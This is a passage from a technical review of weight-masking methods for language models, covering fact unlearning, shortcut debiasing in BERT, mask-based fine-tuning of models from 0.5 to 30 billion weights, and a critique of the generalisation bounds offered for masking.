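| Without L_target | −7 | −3.2 | +0.2 |
| Without L_facts | +21,141 | +1,698 | +0.2 |
| Without L_text | +260 | +9.0 | +25.9 |

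Without L_target, nothing pushes the model to forget the target facts, and it gets slightly better at them. Without L_facts, the mask suppresses facts of every kind, but it would look by far the best to anyone who measured only the target facts and ordinary text. Without L_text, the model gets much worse at predicting ordinary sentences. There is no run without L_removed, because without it the search stays at about the number of removals it started with.

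Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, also found that removing memorised text requires a preservation term. They trained small four-layer models from scratch on data with planted sequences, in which one fixed token repeated after a trigger. They then learned masks over the trained weights. Their Subnet method finds and deletes a subnetwork that reproduces the planted sequences. BalancedSubnet adds a penalty for choosing weights that other sequences need.

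| Method | Number sequences: planted text recalled / accuracy | Wikipedia text: planted text recalled / perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.5% / 97.0% | 100% / 63.2 |
| Subnet | 1.1% / 61.6% | 96.8% / 109.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0% / 96.8% | 0% / 71.9 |
| Fine-tuning on clean and corrected data | 0% / 97.0% | 0% / 57.9 |

Subnet damaged both models and removed almost nothing on Wikipedia text. A subnetwork that can produce a sequence also contains weights the model uses for other things, just as addition and multiplication shared weights in the previous section. BalancedSubnet removed all the planted text but raised perplexity on Wikipedia by 14%, while fine-tuning lowered it. The mask was faster, taking 918 seconds against 3,761 for fine-tuning.

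### How cleanly GPT-2 loses a fact

Bayazit and colleagues masked the upper half of GPT-2's blocks in their main experiments. For WordNet, a database of word meanings, they trained masks against seven groups of 11 to 19 facts, with three random seeds each. The masks removed an average of 1.4% of the weights they covered. The researchers call this 98.6% sparsity because they measure the sparsity of the removed subnetwork, not the remaining model. The table gives average perplexity.

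| Removed from GPT-2 small | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 162 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| 1.4% of weights, chosen by the mask | 753 | 73.0 | 38.2 |
| 1.4% of weights, at random | 187 | 87.8 | 39.9 |
| 4.7% of neurons, chosen by the mask | 878 | 95.4 | 41.8 |

The learned mask damaged the target facts far more than random removal did, and damaged everything else less. Masks over whole neurons also suppressed the target facts, but they harmed other facts too. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that a neuron often serves several purposes, which a mask over single weights can separate better. Weight masks gave similar results on three larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion weights.

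The average combines very different results for different groups of facts. Perplexity rose by 2,217 for facts about magnitude but only by 62 for facts about buildings. The researchers also selected training checkpoints for a large rise on the target and a small one elsewhere, which favours clean-looking results.

The masked model still predicted the right word better than uniform guessing would. Its perplexity was 753, whereas equal probabilities across GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give 50,257. The right word fell from about 45th place to about 366th on average, which is still in the top 1% of the vocabulary. Judging by the size of GPT-2's blocks, 1.4% of the weights the mask covers is about 600,000, or tens of thousands per fact, so the method is selective but far from isolating the few weights that hold a fact.

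### Does the fact come back?

If a mask has removed a fact, the model should also fail to recall it when the question is reworded. Bayazit and colleagues tested this with 20 other wordings of three groups of facts. Perplexity on the target facts rose by 492 to 916, and performance on other facts did not get noticeably worse. They conclude that the removal carries over to new wordings.

However, the effect is much weaker in relative terms. GPT-2 small was already bad at these wordings, with an average perplexity of about 3,200 on target facts before any removal. An increase of between 492 and 916 is therefore about 15–28%, while perplexity on the same three groups at least doubled in the training wording. The test gives some evidence of generalisation, but the model could barely state the facts in these wordings beforehand, so there was little ability to remove.

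They also tested whether later training could make up for the missing weights, using CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday questions with five possible answers each. They trained a mask to remove facts needed for 363 of the test questions, then trained the remaining model on the benchmark's training questions in three ways. The table gives accuracy on the 363 questions.

| What they trained afterwards | Nothing removed | Random weights removed | Chosen weights removed |
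|---|---|---|---|
| Task head only | 37.2% | 34.0% | 22.8% |
| LoRA | 48.7% | 46.9% | 44.7% |
| All weights | 42.8% | 45.2% | 39.2% |

With only a new head, the model scored little above the 20% expected from guessing. With LoRA, most of the accuracy loss disappeared, and the gap between chosen and random weights shrank to 2.2 points, less than the standard error of about 2.6 points for an accuracy measured on 363 questions. With full fine-tuning, accuracy fell by 3.6 points on the affected questions but by 5.1 on the whole test set, so the damage no longer looks specific to the removed facts.

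Bayazit and colleagues read the results more favourably, as evidence that the model struggles to recover the missing knowledge. To support this, they split the 363 questions in half and trained a mask against only one half. Accuracy was on average 3.6 points lower on that half than on the other, which suggests that some of the loss is specific to the targeted questions. But the training questions were not chosen to restore the removed facts. A harder test would be to train on a few of the removed facts and see whether the rest came back, as someone trying to recover them would.

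Each mask also appears to remove only some of the weights that help the model state a fact. When two masks were trained against the same facts with different seeds, only 3–4% of the weights removed by either were removed by both. Removing every weight selected by any of three such masks raised perplexity on the target facts by 1,984, compared with 379 for a single mask, and raised perplexity on other facts by 45. Removing only the weights common to all three raised target perplexity by just 8. Later training could strengthen the weights for these facts that a single mask leaves in place.

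Other ways of making a model forget have similar problems. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) warns that knowledge removed by changing a model's weights may reappear after fine-tuning or with carefully designed prompts. Its own method leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes only when the model starts to generate text related to the unwanted knowledge. *GROM* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning often hides knowledge behind very small weight changes, and that rounding the weights to save memory erases these changes. Rounding should be less of a problem for a binary mask, because a deleted weight normally stays at zero. The mask doesn't protect against further training, which can give the deleted weights new values or change the weights around them.

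### Training a mask against a shortcut

A shortcut is harder to target than a fact because it can affect any example. In MNLI, the first sentence often implies the second when the two share many words, and often contradicts it when the second contains a word such as "not". A model can score well by relying on these cues.

Researchers usually train a separate, deliberately weak bias model that relies on the shortcut, then use its predictions to change the loss. Liu and colleagues mainly used a method called product of experts:

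L = −log softmax(log p + log b)_y

where p and b are the probabilities from the main model and the bias model, and y is the right answer. Suppose the main model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and the two wrong answers 0.3 each. The ordinary loss is 0.92. If the bias model gives the right answer 0.9 and each wrong one 0.05, the combined loss is only 0.08, so the main model learns little from an example that the shortcut already solves. If the bias model instead gives 0.9 to a wrong answer and 0.05 to the right one, the loss is 2.72. Examples where the shortcut fails therefore dominate training. No separate preservation term is needed, because the loss still rewards right answers.

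Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, applied a related loss to BERT-base models they had already fine-tuned. Their results can show whether deleting weights undoes a shortcut, but not what pretraining left in the model, since fine-tuning may have created both the shortcut and the features that replace it. They tested the MNLI models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words but in which the first sentence often doesn't imply the second. Guessing scores 50% on HANS. They also used MNLI pairs in which the second sentence contains a negation word but still follows from the first. The table gives average accuracy over five seeds.

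| Fine-tuned BERT-base | MNLI | HANS | Negation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 84.4 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Mask trained with the ordinary loss | 83.2 | 64.2 | 77.9 |
| Mask, bias model trained on 2,000 examples | 81.9 | 68.7 | 75.6 |
| Mask, very small bias model | 82.2 | 67.9 | 74.0 |
| Mask, bias model that sees only the second sentence | 82.9 | 64.3 | 79.0 |

The best mask raised accuracy by 6.7 points on HANS and lowered it by 2.5 points on MNLI. It worked about as well as retraining the whole model with the same kind of loss, which gave similar HANS scores of 67.1 and 67.8. Masking worked less well on fact-checking, where one mask raised accuracy on a bias test by 0.8 points and another lowered it by 0.7.

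### Less biased subnetworks in pretrained BERT

Liu and colleagues trained masks over fine-tuned and pretrained BERT. Fine-tuned BERT kept at least 95% of its original performance after masks removed 20–70% of its weights, and it did better than before on test sets designed so that the shortcuts fail. Masking half the weights of two other fine-tuned models raised HANS accuracy from 68.3% to 75.2% for RoBERTa-base and from 69.4% to 75.4% for BERT-large, while MNLI accuracy fell by less than two points.

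In pretrained BERT, masks that removed up to half the weights performed about as well as a full BERT fine-tuned with the product-of-experts loss. Pretrained BERT had never learned to do MNLI, so these masks taught it the task with less reliance on the shortcut, rather than removing a shortcut it had already learned. Liu and colleagues conclude that robust subnetworks already exist in pretrained BERT. The weights did already exist, but training on the task determined which ones to keep, and the experiments don't include a randomly reset BERT to show how much of the solution came from pretraining.

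Fine-tuning also helped. At 70% sparsity, masks over pretrained BERT were less accurate than masks over fine-tuned BERT, especially clearly on HANS, but starting from a model about 55% of the way through fine-tuning almost closed the gap.

Liu and colleagues added the 30,000 HANS training examples to the mask's training data and found a subnetwork of fine-tuned BERT with nearly 100% accuracy on HANS. They present this as an upper limit on what masks can do and call the subnetworks "almost unbiased". A mask can therefore solve HANS without any change to the remaining weights. But this is weak evidence that the model has stopped relying on word overlap in general, because the mask may have learned patterns specific to HANS.

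One follow-up experiment suggests that the choice of weights has a lasting effect. After the mask found this way in pretrained BERT removed half the weights, and the rest were fine-tuned with the ordinary loss, the model still scored nearly 90% on HANS. If that fine-tuning used only MNLI, as the description suggests, it could have reintroduced the shortcut but mostly did not.

### Does the shortcut disappear, or only its effect on one test?

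In Meissner and colleagues' results, the two masks that helped most on HANS lowered accuracy on the negation pairs by 2.9 and 4.5 points. A mask trained with a bias model that was given only the second sentence, which contains the negation word, raised accuracy on those pairs by 0.6 points but did no better on HANS than an ordinary mask. Each mask reduced reliance on the shortcut its bias model captured but did little or nothing about the other one.

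The score on negation pairs may have dropped because training against word overlap makes a model more reluctant to answer "implies", not because the model relied more on negation words. The first sentence implies the second in all of these pairs, so that reluctance would lower the score however the model handled "not". A set with a mixture of right answers could separate the two explanations.

Meissner and colleagues present the differences between masks as an advantage, because a user can store several masks and switch between them. Switching helps only if the user knows which shortcut matters for a given input, and it doesn't produce a single model free of both shortcuts.

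Test scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. PAWS tests whether models can detect paraphrases, using pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words. In the version built from Quora questions, 71.8% of the pairs are not paraphrases. Liu and colleagues found that some models with 70–90% of their weights masked out scored higher on PAWS while their performance on the original task collapsed. They warn that even random guessing can beat a biased model on this set, so a gain is meaningful only if performance on the original task doesn't fall much.

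*Bias In, Bias Out?* gives an example of two shortcuts interacting. Its masks remove whole neurons from models already trained on a task. One model learned to recognise digits on a background with one colour on the left and another on the right, and both colours usually matched the digit.

| Colours that match the digit | Original model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% |
| Left only | 97.2% | 88.8% |
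| Right only | 30.3% | 44.5% |
| Neither | 5.2% | 7.7% |

The mask made the model rely somewhat less on the left-hand colour. But when neither colour matched, accuracy was still below the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. According to the paper, its masks work poorly against several biases at once. Fine-tuning the remaining weights raised that accuracy to 13.7%.

The same method worked better on BERT with a single bias. The model classified online comments as toxic or not, and tended to use mentions of sensitive topics as a cue. A mask raised accuracy on the group of comments with the lowest accuracy from 59.6% to 80.4%. However, this mask was selected because it performed best on a validation set. The mask from the end of training reached only 67.9%, so more than half the gain depended on having suitable data for choosing among masks.

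In an experiment on digits with a single background colour, giving more weight in the loss to examples where the colour was misleading raised the masked model's accuracy from 91.9% to 96.0%. A loss term that penalised information about the colour inside the network led the mask to remove more of the network but made no clear difference to accuracy. The model therefore became less biased mainly because of how training weighted the examples.

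*Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers* (2021) measured the information inside the model more directly. It trained masks on BERT to separate a tweet's toxicity from its dialect. The masked model scored 70.4 at detecting toxicity, against 66.4 for an earlier method, and its score for leaking the author's race was 59.8 instead of 86.6. This is better evidence of removal than accuracy on one test set, though some information about race may well have remained.

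Social biases may also depend on the situation. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) pruned neurons to reduce racial bias in a language model's answers. Average bias fell to nearly zero when the test questions came from the same context as those used to choose the neurons. When the researchers chose neurons using financial decisions and tested the model on commercial transactions, bias fell by only about 40%. They suggest that the model represents racial bias partly in domain-specific ways, so whoever deploys a model may need to correct it for each use.

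### Masks that choose which weights to change

Several methods that use a mask to remove biases or knowledge do not rely on deletion alone. In *SWiFT*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) debiased models that diagnose diseases from skin photographs and chest X-rays. They estimated how much each weight contributed to the bias and how much to correct diagnoses. The resulting soft mask scales each weight's updates during a few epochs of fine-tuning, so weights that contribute mostly to bias change most. They argue that removing neurons can also destroy features needed for diagnosis. Adjusting weights can weaken a harmful connection without removing it.

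*Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) applies a binary mask to a learned update. The method first trains an update that makes the model refuse questions about sensitive information, but the model then also refuses harmless questions. To correct this, the method trains a second update on a few examples of knowledge to keep, and the mask deletes the parts of the refusal update that strongly oppose the second one.

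*Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) comes closer to ordinary masking because it deletes weights. It chooses which ones to delete using pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention, such as men or women, then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. The reduction in bias could therefore come from the deletions, the adjustments or both. Researchers can attribute a change to deletion alone only when the remaining weights stay frozen, as in the GPT-2 and BERT experiments.

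## Does masking work on larger generative models?

Lu and colleagues found in November 2026 that binary masks can adapt generative language models with 7 to 30 billion weights about as well as full fine-tuning, at least for mathematics problems and with reinforcement learning. In two earlier papers, a group at Northeastern University reported masks that beat full fine-tuning. But in one the group masked models that had already been fully fine-tuned, and in the other it mainly used soft masks.

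### Masking a model after fine-tuning it

Zhang and colleagues used a mask to refine models that they had already fully fine-tuned. They fine-tuned each model for up to four passes through the training data and kept the best-scoring checkpoint. They then trained a mask that removed 10% of the weights in four neighbouring layers, using up to two more passes through the same data.

The table gives scores before and after masking. GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on length.

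| Model | GSM8K: fine-tuned / masked | HumanEval: fine-tuned / masked | IFEval: fine-tuned / masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.8 / 47.3 | 29.4 / 31.8 | 41.2 / 44.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 / 77.3 | 51.0 / 53.5 | 59.6 / 65.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.7 / 70.8 | 50.5 / 52.0 | 55.6 / 59.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 85.9 / 86.9 | 75.0 / 76.0 | 70.3 / 76.8 |

Masking also helped on three other tests, so it raised the score in all 24 comparisons. Longer fine-tuning, however, lowered Llama 3.1's score from 76.8 to 74.4 on GSM8K and from 59.6 to 57.5 on IFEval. Deleting random weights or the smallest weights usually lowered scores too, so the gains depend on which weights the mask removes.

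Many of the gains amount to a handful of questions. HumanEval has 164 problems, so Llama 2's 2.4-point gain is about four problems. Llama 3.1's half-point gain on GSM8K is about seven problems out of 1,320. Its 6.0-point gain on IFEval is about 32 prompts out of 541, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

The choice of layers probably inflates the gains. Zhang and colleagues picked the layers by trial, and their paper lists training and test sets but no validation sets, so they seem to have compared layers on the same benchmarks they later used to measure the improvement. If the eight groups of four layers in Llama's 32 were equally good and each score had a random error of one point, the best group would look 1.4 points better than average. Part of this apparent advantage would carry over to the final result because the questions are the same.

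For mathematics, the best four-layer group was layers 4–7 in Llama 2 7B but layers 24–27 in Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the benefit credited to deletion could come from restricting further training to a well-chosen part of the model. A useful control would be to search for the best four layers in the same way and then fine-tune their weights normally.

Masking about 10% of the weights across all layers avoids the search, but the results were mixed. Llama 2's GSM8K score rose from 46.9 to 49.0, a larger gain than with the four-layer mask, while Llama 3.1's fell from 77.0 to 74.1. Zhang and colleagues suspect that 10% is too much to mask across a whole model. In two vision-language models, masking only 1% of the weights across all layers improved on full fine-tuning in all six tests, which fits that explanation.

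A mask trained for one task can reduce performance on another. The instruction-following mask lowered Llama 3.1's HumanEval score from 50.0 to 44.5 but barely changed its GSM8K score. Zhang and colleagues expected such losses because the mask is meant to specialise the model. They also masked models fine-tuned on mathematics, coding and instructions together, which raised Llama 3.1's scores by 0.9 points on GSM8K, 1.9 on HumanEval and 2.3 on IFEval. The choice of training data affected coding far more than the mask did, since fine-tuning on the mixed data had already brought the HumanEval score to 64.4, compared with 51.0 after fine-tuning on coding alone.

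The mask might work simply by reducing overfitting. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared it with two standard remedies on a 1.3-billion-weight coding model. The fine-tuned model scored 50.5. Dropout raised the score to 50.7, stronger weight decay left it at 50.5, and the mask raised it to 51.2. The mask's half-point lead over dropout on one benchmark does not rule out the overfitting explanation.

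### Masking vision-language models directly

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, Zhang and colleagues skip the fine-tuning stage and mask pretrained language models. A frozen image encoder turns a picture into vectors, and a small projector converts these into a form the language model can use. The masks cover the projector and the language model.

The main method is a soft mask with entries σ(s/T), where s is the score and T is the temperature. The table gives accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about the contents of photographs, and TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs.

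| Language model | GQA: fine-tuned / LoRA / soft mask | TextVQA: fine-tuned / LoRA / soft mask |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 58.3 / 55.6 / 59.5 | 48.2 / 45.5 / 49.4 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 57.3 / 57.5 / 58.1 | 47.9 / 47.9 / 48.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 60.9 / 58.3 / 61.6 | 50.7 / 48.0 / 52.3 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 60.5 / 59.8 / 61.9 | 56.5 / 53.7 / 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.7 / 63.9 / 65.6 | 64.0 / 63.7 / 65.3 |
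| Qwen2.5 14B | 65.6 / 65.3 / 66.5 | 66.1 / 66.0 / 67.2 |

The soft mask beat both alternatives on all six tests for each of these models. Results for the four smaller models are averaged over five seeds, and most of the gains over full fine-tuning are larger than the standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points. But the team chose the starting score and temperature for each of these four models by its results on MMMU, one of the six tests. The two larger Qwen models are a fairer test in this respect, because the team reused the settings from the smallest Qwen model without another search.

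These results are weak evidence about deletion, because a soft mask can shrink weights without removing them. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, every score starts at 7.0 with a temperature of 2.3, which makes every mask entry 0.954. Training therefore begins with all the masked weights 4.6% smaller than their pretrained values. Scaling weights this way is closer to restricted fine-tuning than to choosing a subnetwork.

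The binary version's accuracy depends strongly on how many weights it removes. The table gives GQA accuracy at the three sparsity levels reported for each model.

| Language model | Fine-tuned | Fewer zeros | Best binary mask | More zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 57.8 | 56.1 (0.01%) | 59.1 (0.05%) | 53.0 (0.1%) |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 56.9 | 56.2 (0.5%) | 57.5 (1%) | 51.2 (1.5%) |
| Gemma 2B | 60.2 | 55.1 (1%) | 61.5 (3%) | 55.4 (5%) |
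| Phi-2 2.7B | 61.2 | 61.1 (0.05%) | 62.1 (0.1%) | 60.7 (0.3%) |

The binary mask does about as well as the soft one and slightly better than fine-tuning at its best setting, but it can fall more than five points below fine-tuning at a neighbouring setting. The best setting differs sixtyfold between models. The team found it by first training a soft mask and counting how many entries ended near zero, so they had to train two masks to get a good binary one.

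The drop from 59.1 to 53.0 on Qwen2.5 probably happened because training failed to find a good mask, rather than because masks are limited. A mask with 0.1% zeros could remove every weight the 0.05% mask removes, plus an equal number that hardly matter. Pruning routinely removes far more weights than that with little damage, so a good mask at 0.1% almost certainly exists.

One possible cause is that the method, as the paper describes it, ranks scores by absolute size but computes the gradient as if the mask entry were the score itself. Suppose a score is −2 and, according to the gradient, keeping the weight would lower the loss. Training then raises the score towards zero, which reduces its absolute size and makes the weight more likely to be removed. This would affect only negative scores, and the paper doesn't report how many there are.

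Across five seeds, the soft masks reached similar performance and overall sparsity, but the positions of the suppressed weights varied between seeds, as they did in BERT. Masks over whole attention heads and neurons were more consistent. They always suppressed the same head in the first layer and about 400 neurons, mostly in the middle layers, but they scored lower than the soft masks.

### Training masks with reinforcement learning

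Lu and colleagues, at New York University and the University of Calgary, came closest to an independent test. Their method, Deletion Tuning, puts a binary mask directly on the released model, but they did not repeat the Northeastern experiments.

The mask covers one matrix in each feed-forward part. Llama and Qwen compute that part as

W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. The numbers from W_gate multiply those from W_up, so the gate controls how strongly each channel reaches the output. Lu and colleagues mask only W_gate. This also avoids the danger of deleting a super weight by accident, since the known ones are in W_down.

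During training, each mask entry is σ(αs), where s is the entry's score and α rises steadily from 1,000 to 10,000. A score of 0.001 gives an entry of 0.73 at the beginning and 0.99995 at the end. The mask therefore becomes nearly binary during training, and replacing it with a strict cut-off at a score of zero changed accuracy by at most 0.08 points. The method does not require setting the sparsity in advance.

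In the main experiments, the model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks them. Training then raises the probability of answers that scored above the average for that problem. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for Llama and the average score on six mathematics tests for Qwen.

| Model | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Mask | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 | 60.5 | 54.4 | −6.1 |
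| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.5 | 82.5 | 81.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.3 | 83.2 | 83.6 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 10.4 | 19.0 | 17.6 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 37.7 | 44.4 | 42.0 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.2 | 51.9 | 52.3 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 44.4 | 54.9 | 55.4 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.4 | 58.4 | 58.5 | +0.1 |

The masks did worse than full fine-tuning on every model with up to 3 billion weights and matched it on every model with 7 billion or more. The masks' small leads on the larger models are not evidence that masking is better. One of the six Qwen tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the six-test average by 0.56 points, which is more than the mask's whole lead on the 7-billion-weight model. On that model, the mask got three more AIME problems right than fine-tuning did and three fewer on AMC, a 40-problem test.

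Lu and colleagues checked whether the comparison was unfair to fine-tuning. They tried two learning rates, each with and without a penalty for departing from the original model, and no combination gave fine-tuning a clear lead. They used one mask configuration for all the main runs, whereas the Northeastern masks benefited from a separate search on each model.

The final masks delete less than 0.05% of each model's weights, and not all of those deletions may matter. The scores start as random draws with a standard deviation of 0.01. Their average is 0.03 for most weights and −0.03 for the one in 2,048 that Wanda, a pruning rule, ranks least important. About 0.18% of the gate weights therefore start switched off, nearly three quarters of them because of the random draw rather than Wanda's ranking. In Llama 3 8B, that is about 0.043% of the whole model, and the share had risen only to 0.046%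 when training ended.

Training may have swapped many deleted weights for others, but the total number deleted barely changed, so some of the final zeros could easily be left over from the random start. The other zeros must account for the improvement. When Lu and colleagues used Wanda to choose the deletions, without training, every model stayed within 2.4 points of its original score, even at the best of eight sparsity levels.

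The masks compress well because they have so few zeros. The Llama 3 8B mask takes 8.4 MB, compared with 10.0 MB for a rank-1 LoRA on all seven matrices in each block. Storing the LoRA at 16 bits instead of 32 would make it smaller than the mask.

Deletion Tuning also disturbed the models' other abilities less than the alternatives did. After training on GSM8K with Deletion Tuning, the models' accuracy on six unrelated tests stayed within one point of the original. Full fine-tuning lowered it by 1.3 to 3.1 points, and the other methods by up to 5.4. One of those other methods trained a random 0.05% of the weights, about as many as the mask deletes, so the small number of changes does not explain the result. Deletion itself may limit the damage, since it can't push a weight beyond zero. However, the fine-tuning runs on GSM8K had no penalty for drifting from the original model, and adding one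 might narrow the gap.

The low starting scores make some of these gains look larger than they are. Llama 3.2 1B was already tuned to follow instructions before the experiment, so its score of 1.2% probably reflects the form of its answers more than its arithmetic. Before masking, Llama 3 8B could solve 95.3% of the GSM8K problems at least once in 128 attempts. The mask raised that to 99.6%, but it raised accuracy on a single attempt much more, from 53.2% to 81.8%. It mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve.

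### Do generalisation bounds explain the results?

Both Northeastern papers offer a theory of why masks should work better on new examples. The first uses a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee that a model's error on new data will probably not exceed its training error by more than a certain amount. That amount grows with the number of bits needed to describe the model. In its usual form, for losses between 0 and 1, the bound is

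L_new ≤ L_train + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2(n − 1)))

where C is the length of the description in bits, n is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Zhang and colleagues argue that masking lowers both terms on the right. The training loss for mathematics falls from 0.101 to 0.085, and a model with some weights missing takes fewer bits to describe. They conclude that the masked model has a lower upper bound.

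For a model with 7 billion weights at 8 bits each, C is 56 billion. The mathematics training data has 679,252 examples. With δ at 0.05, the square root is 169.0 for the fine-tuned model and 168.6 for the masked one, using the paper's figure for the share of weights removed. The fine-tuned model's value rises to 346 for coding and 538 for instruction-following, which both have less data.

The loss is between 0 and 1, and both bounds are far above 1, so neither rules out any possible loss. The second bound is slightly lower, but that gives no reason to expect a lower loss.

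Even the difference of 0.4 is too large, because the paper assumes that the mask removes 2.7% of the model. Four of 32 layers hold about an eighth of the weights, so removing a tenth of the weights in those layers removes only about 1.2% of the model. Recording which weights are missing takes up nearly all the space saved, so the bound falls by only about 0.02. For Qwen3 14B, which has 40 layers, the masked model's description is slightly longer than the original's, yet its scores also rose.

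Description length also can't be used to tell a good mask from a bad one, because random masks with the same number of zeros shorten the description equally, and they made the models worse. The only remaining evidence is the lower training loss. This is weak support because longer fine-tuning normally lowers training loss too, and here longer fine-tuning hurt performance on the tests.

The same paper argues that masking leads to a flatter region of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. The proof takes the curvature at the fine-tuned weights and removes the directions of the deleted weights. But the masked model is at a different point, where the curvature in the remaining directions may be different. The paper's loss plots do look flatter after masking, but the proof does not explain why.

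In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, Zhang and colleagues make a more careful argument. They compare the updates that each method can make within the same distance r of the pretrained weights. Masking allows only some of the updates that fine-tuning does, so the possible masked models are a subset of the possible fine-tuned models. A subset can't fit random labels better than the full set, so the penalty in another standard bound, based on Rademacher complexity, is no larger for masking.

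This proof shows that masking is more restricted than fine-tuning at a matched distance, but not that it generalises better, because the smaller set of models it can reach may not contain a good one. The proof would also apply to LoRA, whose updates are a subset of those available to fine-tuning, yet LoRA scored below full fine-tuning in most of the paper's comparisons. The distances may also differ in practice. The soft mask on Qwen2.5 0.5B starts by shrinking every weight by 4.6%, whereas fine-tuning left BERT's weights very close to their pretrained values.

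Another bound in the paper applies to binary masks, and its penalty counts only the bits needed to list the deleted weights. For the best mask on Qwen2.5 0.5B, that list takes about 2.2 million bits. With roughly 665,000 training examples, the penalty is about 1.1, compared with 55 for a fine-tuned model at 16 bits per weight. A penalty of 1.1 is almost low enough for a meaningful guarantee, but the penalty for Gemma 2B, whose best mask has 3% zeros, is about 14. The bound is also of little use for the soft masks behind the main results, because it assumes that nearly all mask entries equal 1.

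Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, show how much an update must be compressed to give a useful accuracy guarantee. They train a model with reinforcement learning and a LoRA, then train a second copy to imitate it using an update with as few as one trained parameter. They round that update to a few possible values. The bound's complexity penalty depends only on the final update, however large the search that led to it. On average, the updates were 14,796 times more compressible than the original LoRAs, and they kept 84–97% of the LoRAs' performance. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy.

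Masks for large models are much larger than that. The 8.4 MB mask for Llama 3 8B, trained on about 7,400 problems, has a penalty of about 57. Even with the first paper's 679,252 mathematics examples, keeping the penalty to 0.1 would limit the mask's description to about 20,000 bits, enough to list roughly 800 deleted weights out of 7 billion.

### How many bits of adaptation does a pretrained model need?

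Whether such a short description could be enough depends on the task and on what the model has already learned. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. If the program can use a pretrained model without counting the model towards its length, that length measures how much information someone must add to the model to reach the score. A compressed mask and the few lines of code that apply it make up one such program.

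Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short ones by compressing a prompt, a set of training examples for the program to fine-tune on, or the weights of a LoRA. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at intermediate lengths, and LoRAs at the longest. All the lengths are upper limits, since a shorter program may exist.

Some of the programs were very short. Before adaptation, the three models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. The best scores found for Olmo3 7B required longer programs, about 5 million bits for GSM8K and 25 million for IFEval.

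By this measure, masks have more than enough bits. An uncompressed mask over 7 billion weights has 1,400 times as many bits as the GSM8K program for Olmo3 7B. The compressed Deletion Tuning mask for Llama 3 8B has about 70 million bits, or 14 times as many as that program, though the models and training differ. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a similar point about methods that store fine-tuning as one bit per weight. Their largest compressed dataset took 30 million bits, while their smallest model has 3 billion weights. The number of bits is therefore unlikely to limit a mask on such tasks. A more likely limit is that each bit can only delete one particular weight.

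Adaptation takes this little information only when earlier training has already taught the model most of what the task requires. The pretrained 3-billion-weight SmolLM3 needed a program of about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 GB, to reach its best GSM8K score. After its developers had trained it further on instructions and reasoning, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. That further training included the GSM8K and IFEval training sets, which may explain part of the change. The Llama models that Lu and colleagues masked had been through a similar stage, so GSM8K is a fairly easy test of what deleting weights can add.

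Reinforcement learning may be an even easier test for masking, because it seems to require little change to the model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can teach Qwen2.5 7B to reason with very small updates, while supervised fine-tuning on worked answers does best with at least a million trained parameters. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a LoRA with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the model could reproduce the accuracy of a model trained by reinforcement learning, using only 100 problems.

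Lu and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning only on the two smaller Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion weights. On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from 14 academic subjects, the mask beat full fine-tuning on both models, scoring 18.6% against 17.0% on the smaller and 22.3% against 21.2% on the larger. On BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the mask scored 5.7% against 8.4% on the smaller model, and both methods scored 11.4% on the larger. They also had Qwen2.5 7B learn from a copy of itself that could see a reference answer. The mask scored 69.1% against 68.0% on using software tools and 70.6% against 71.2% on chemistry questions. Masks can therefore learn from more than right-or-wrong rewards, but both methods scored low on the supervised tasks.
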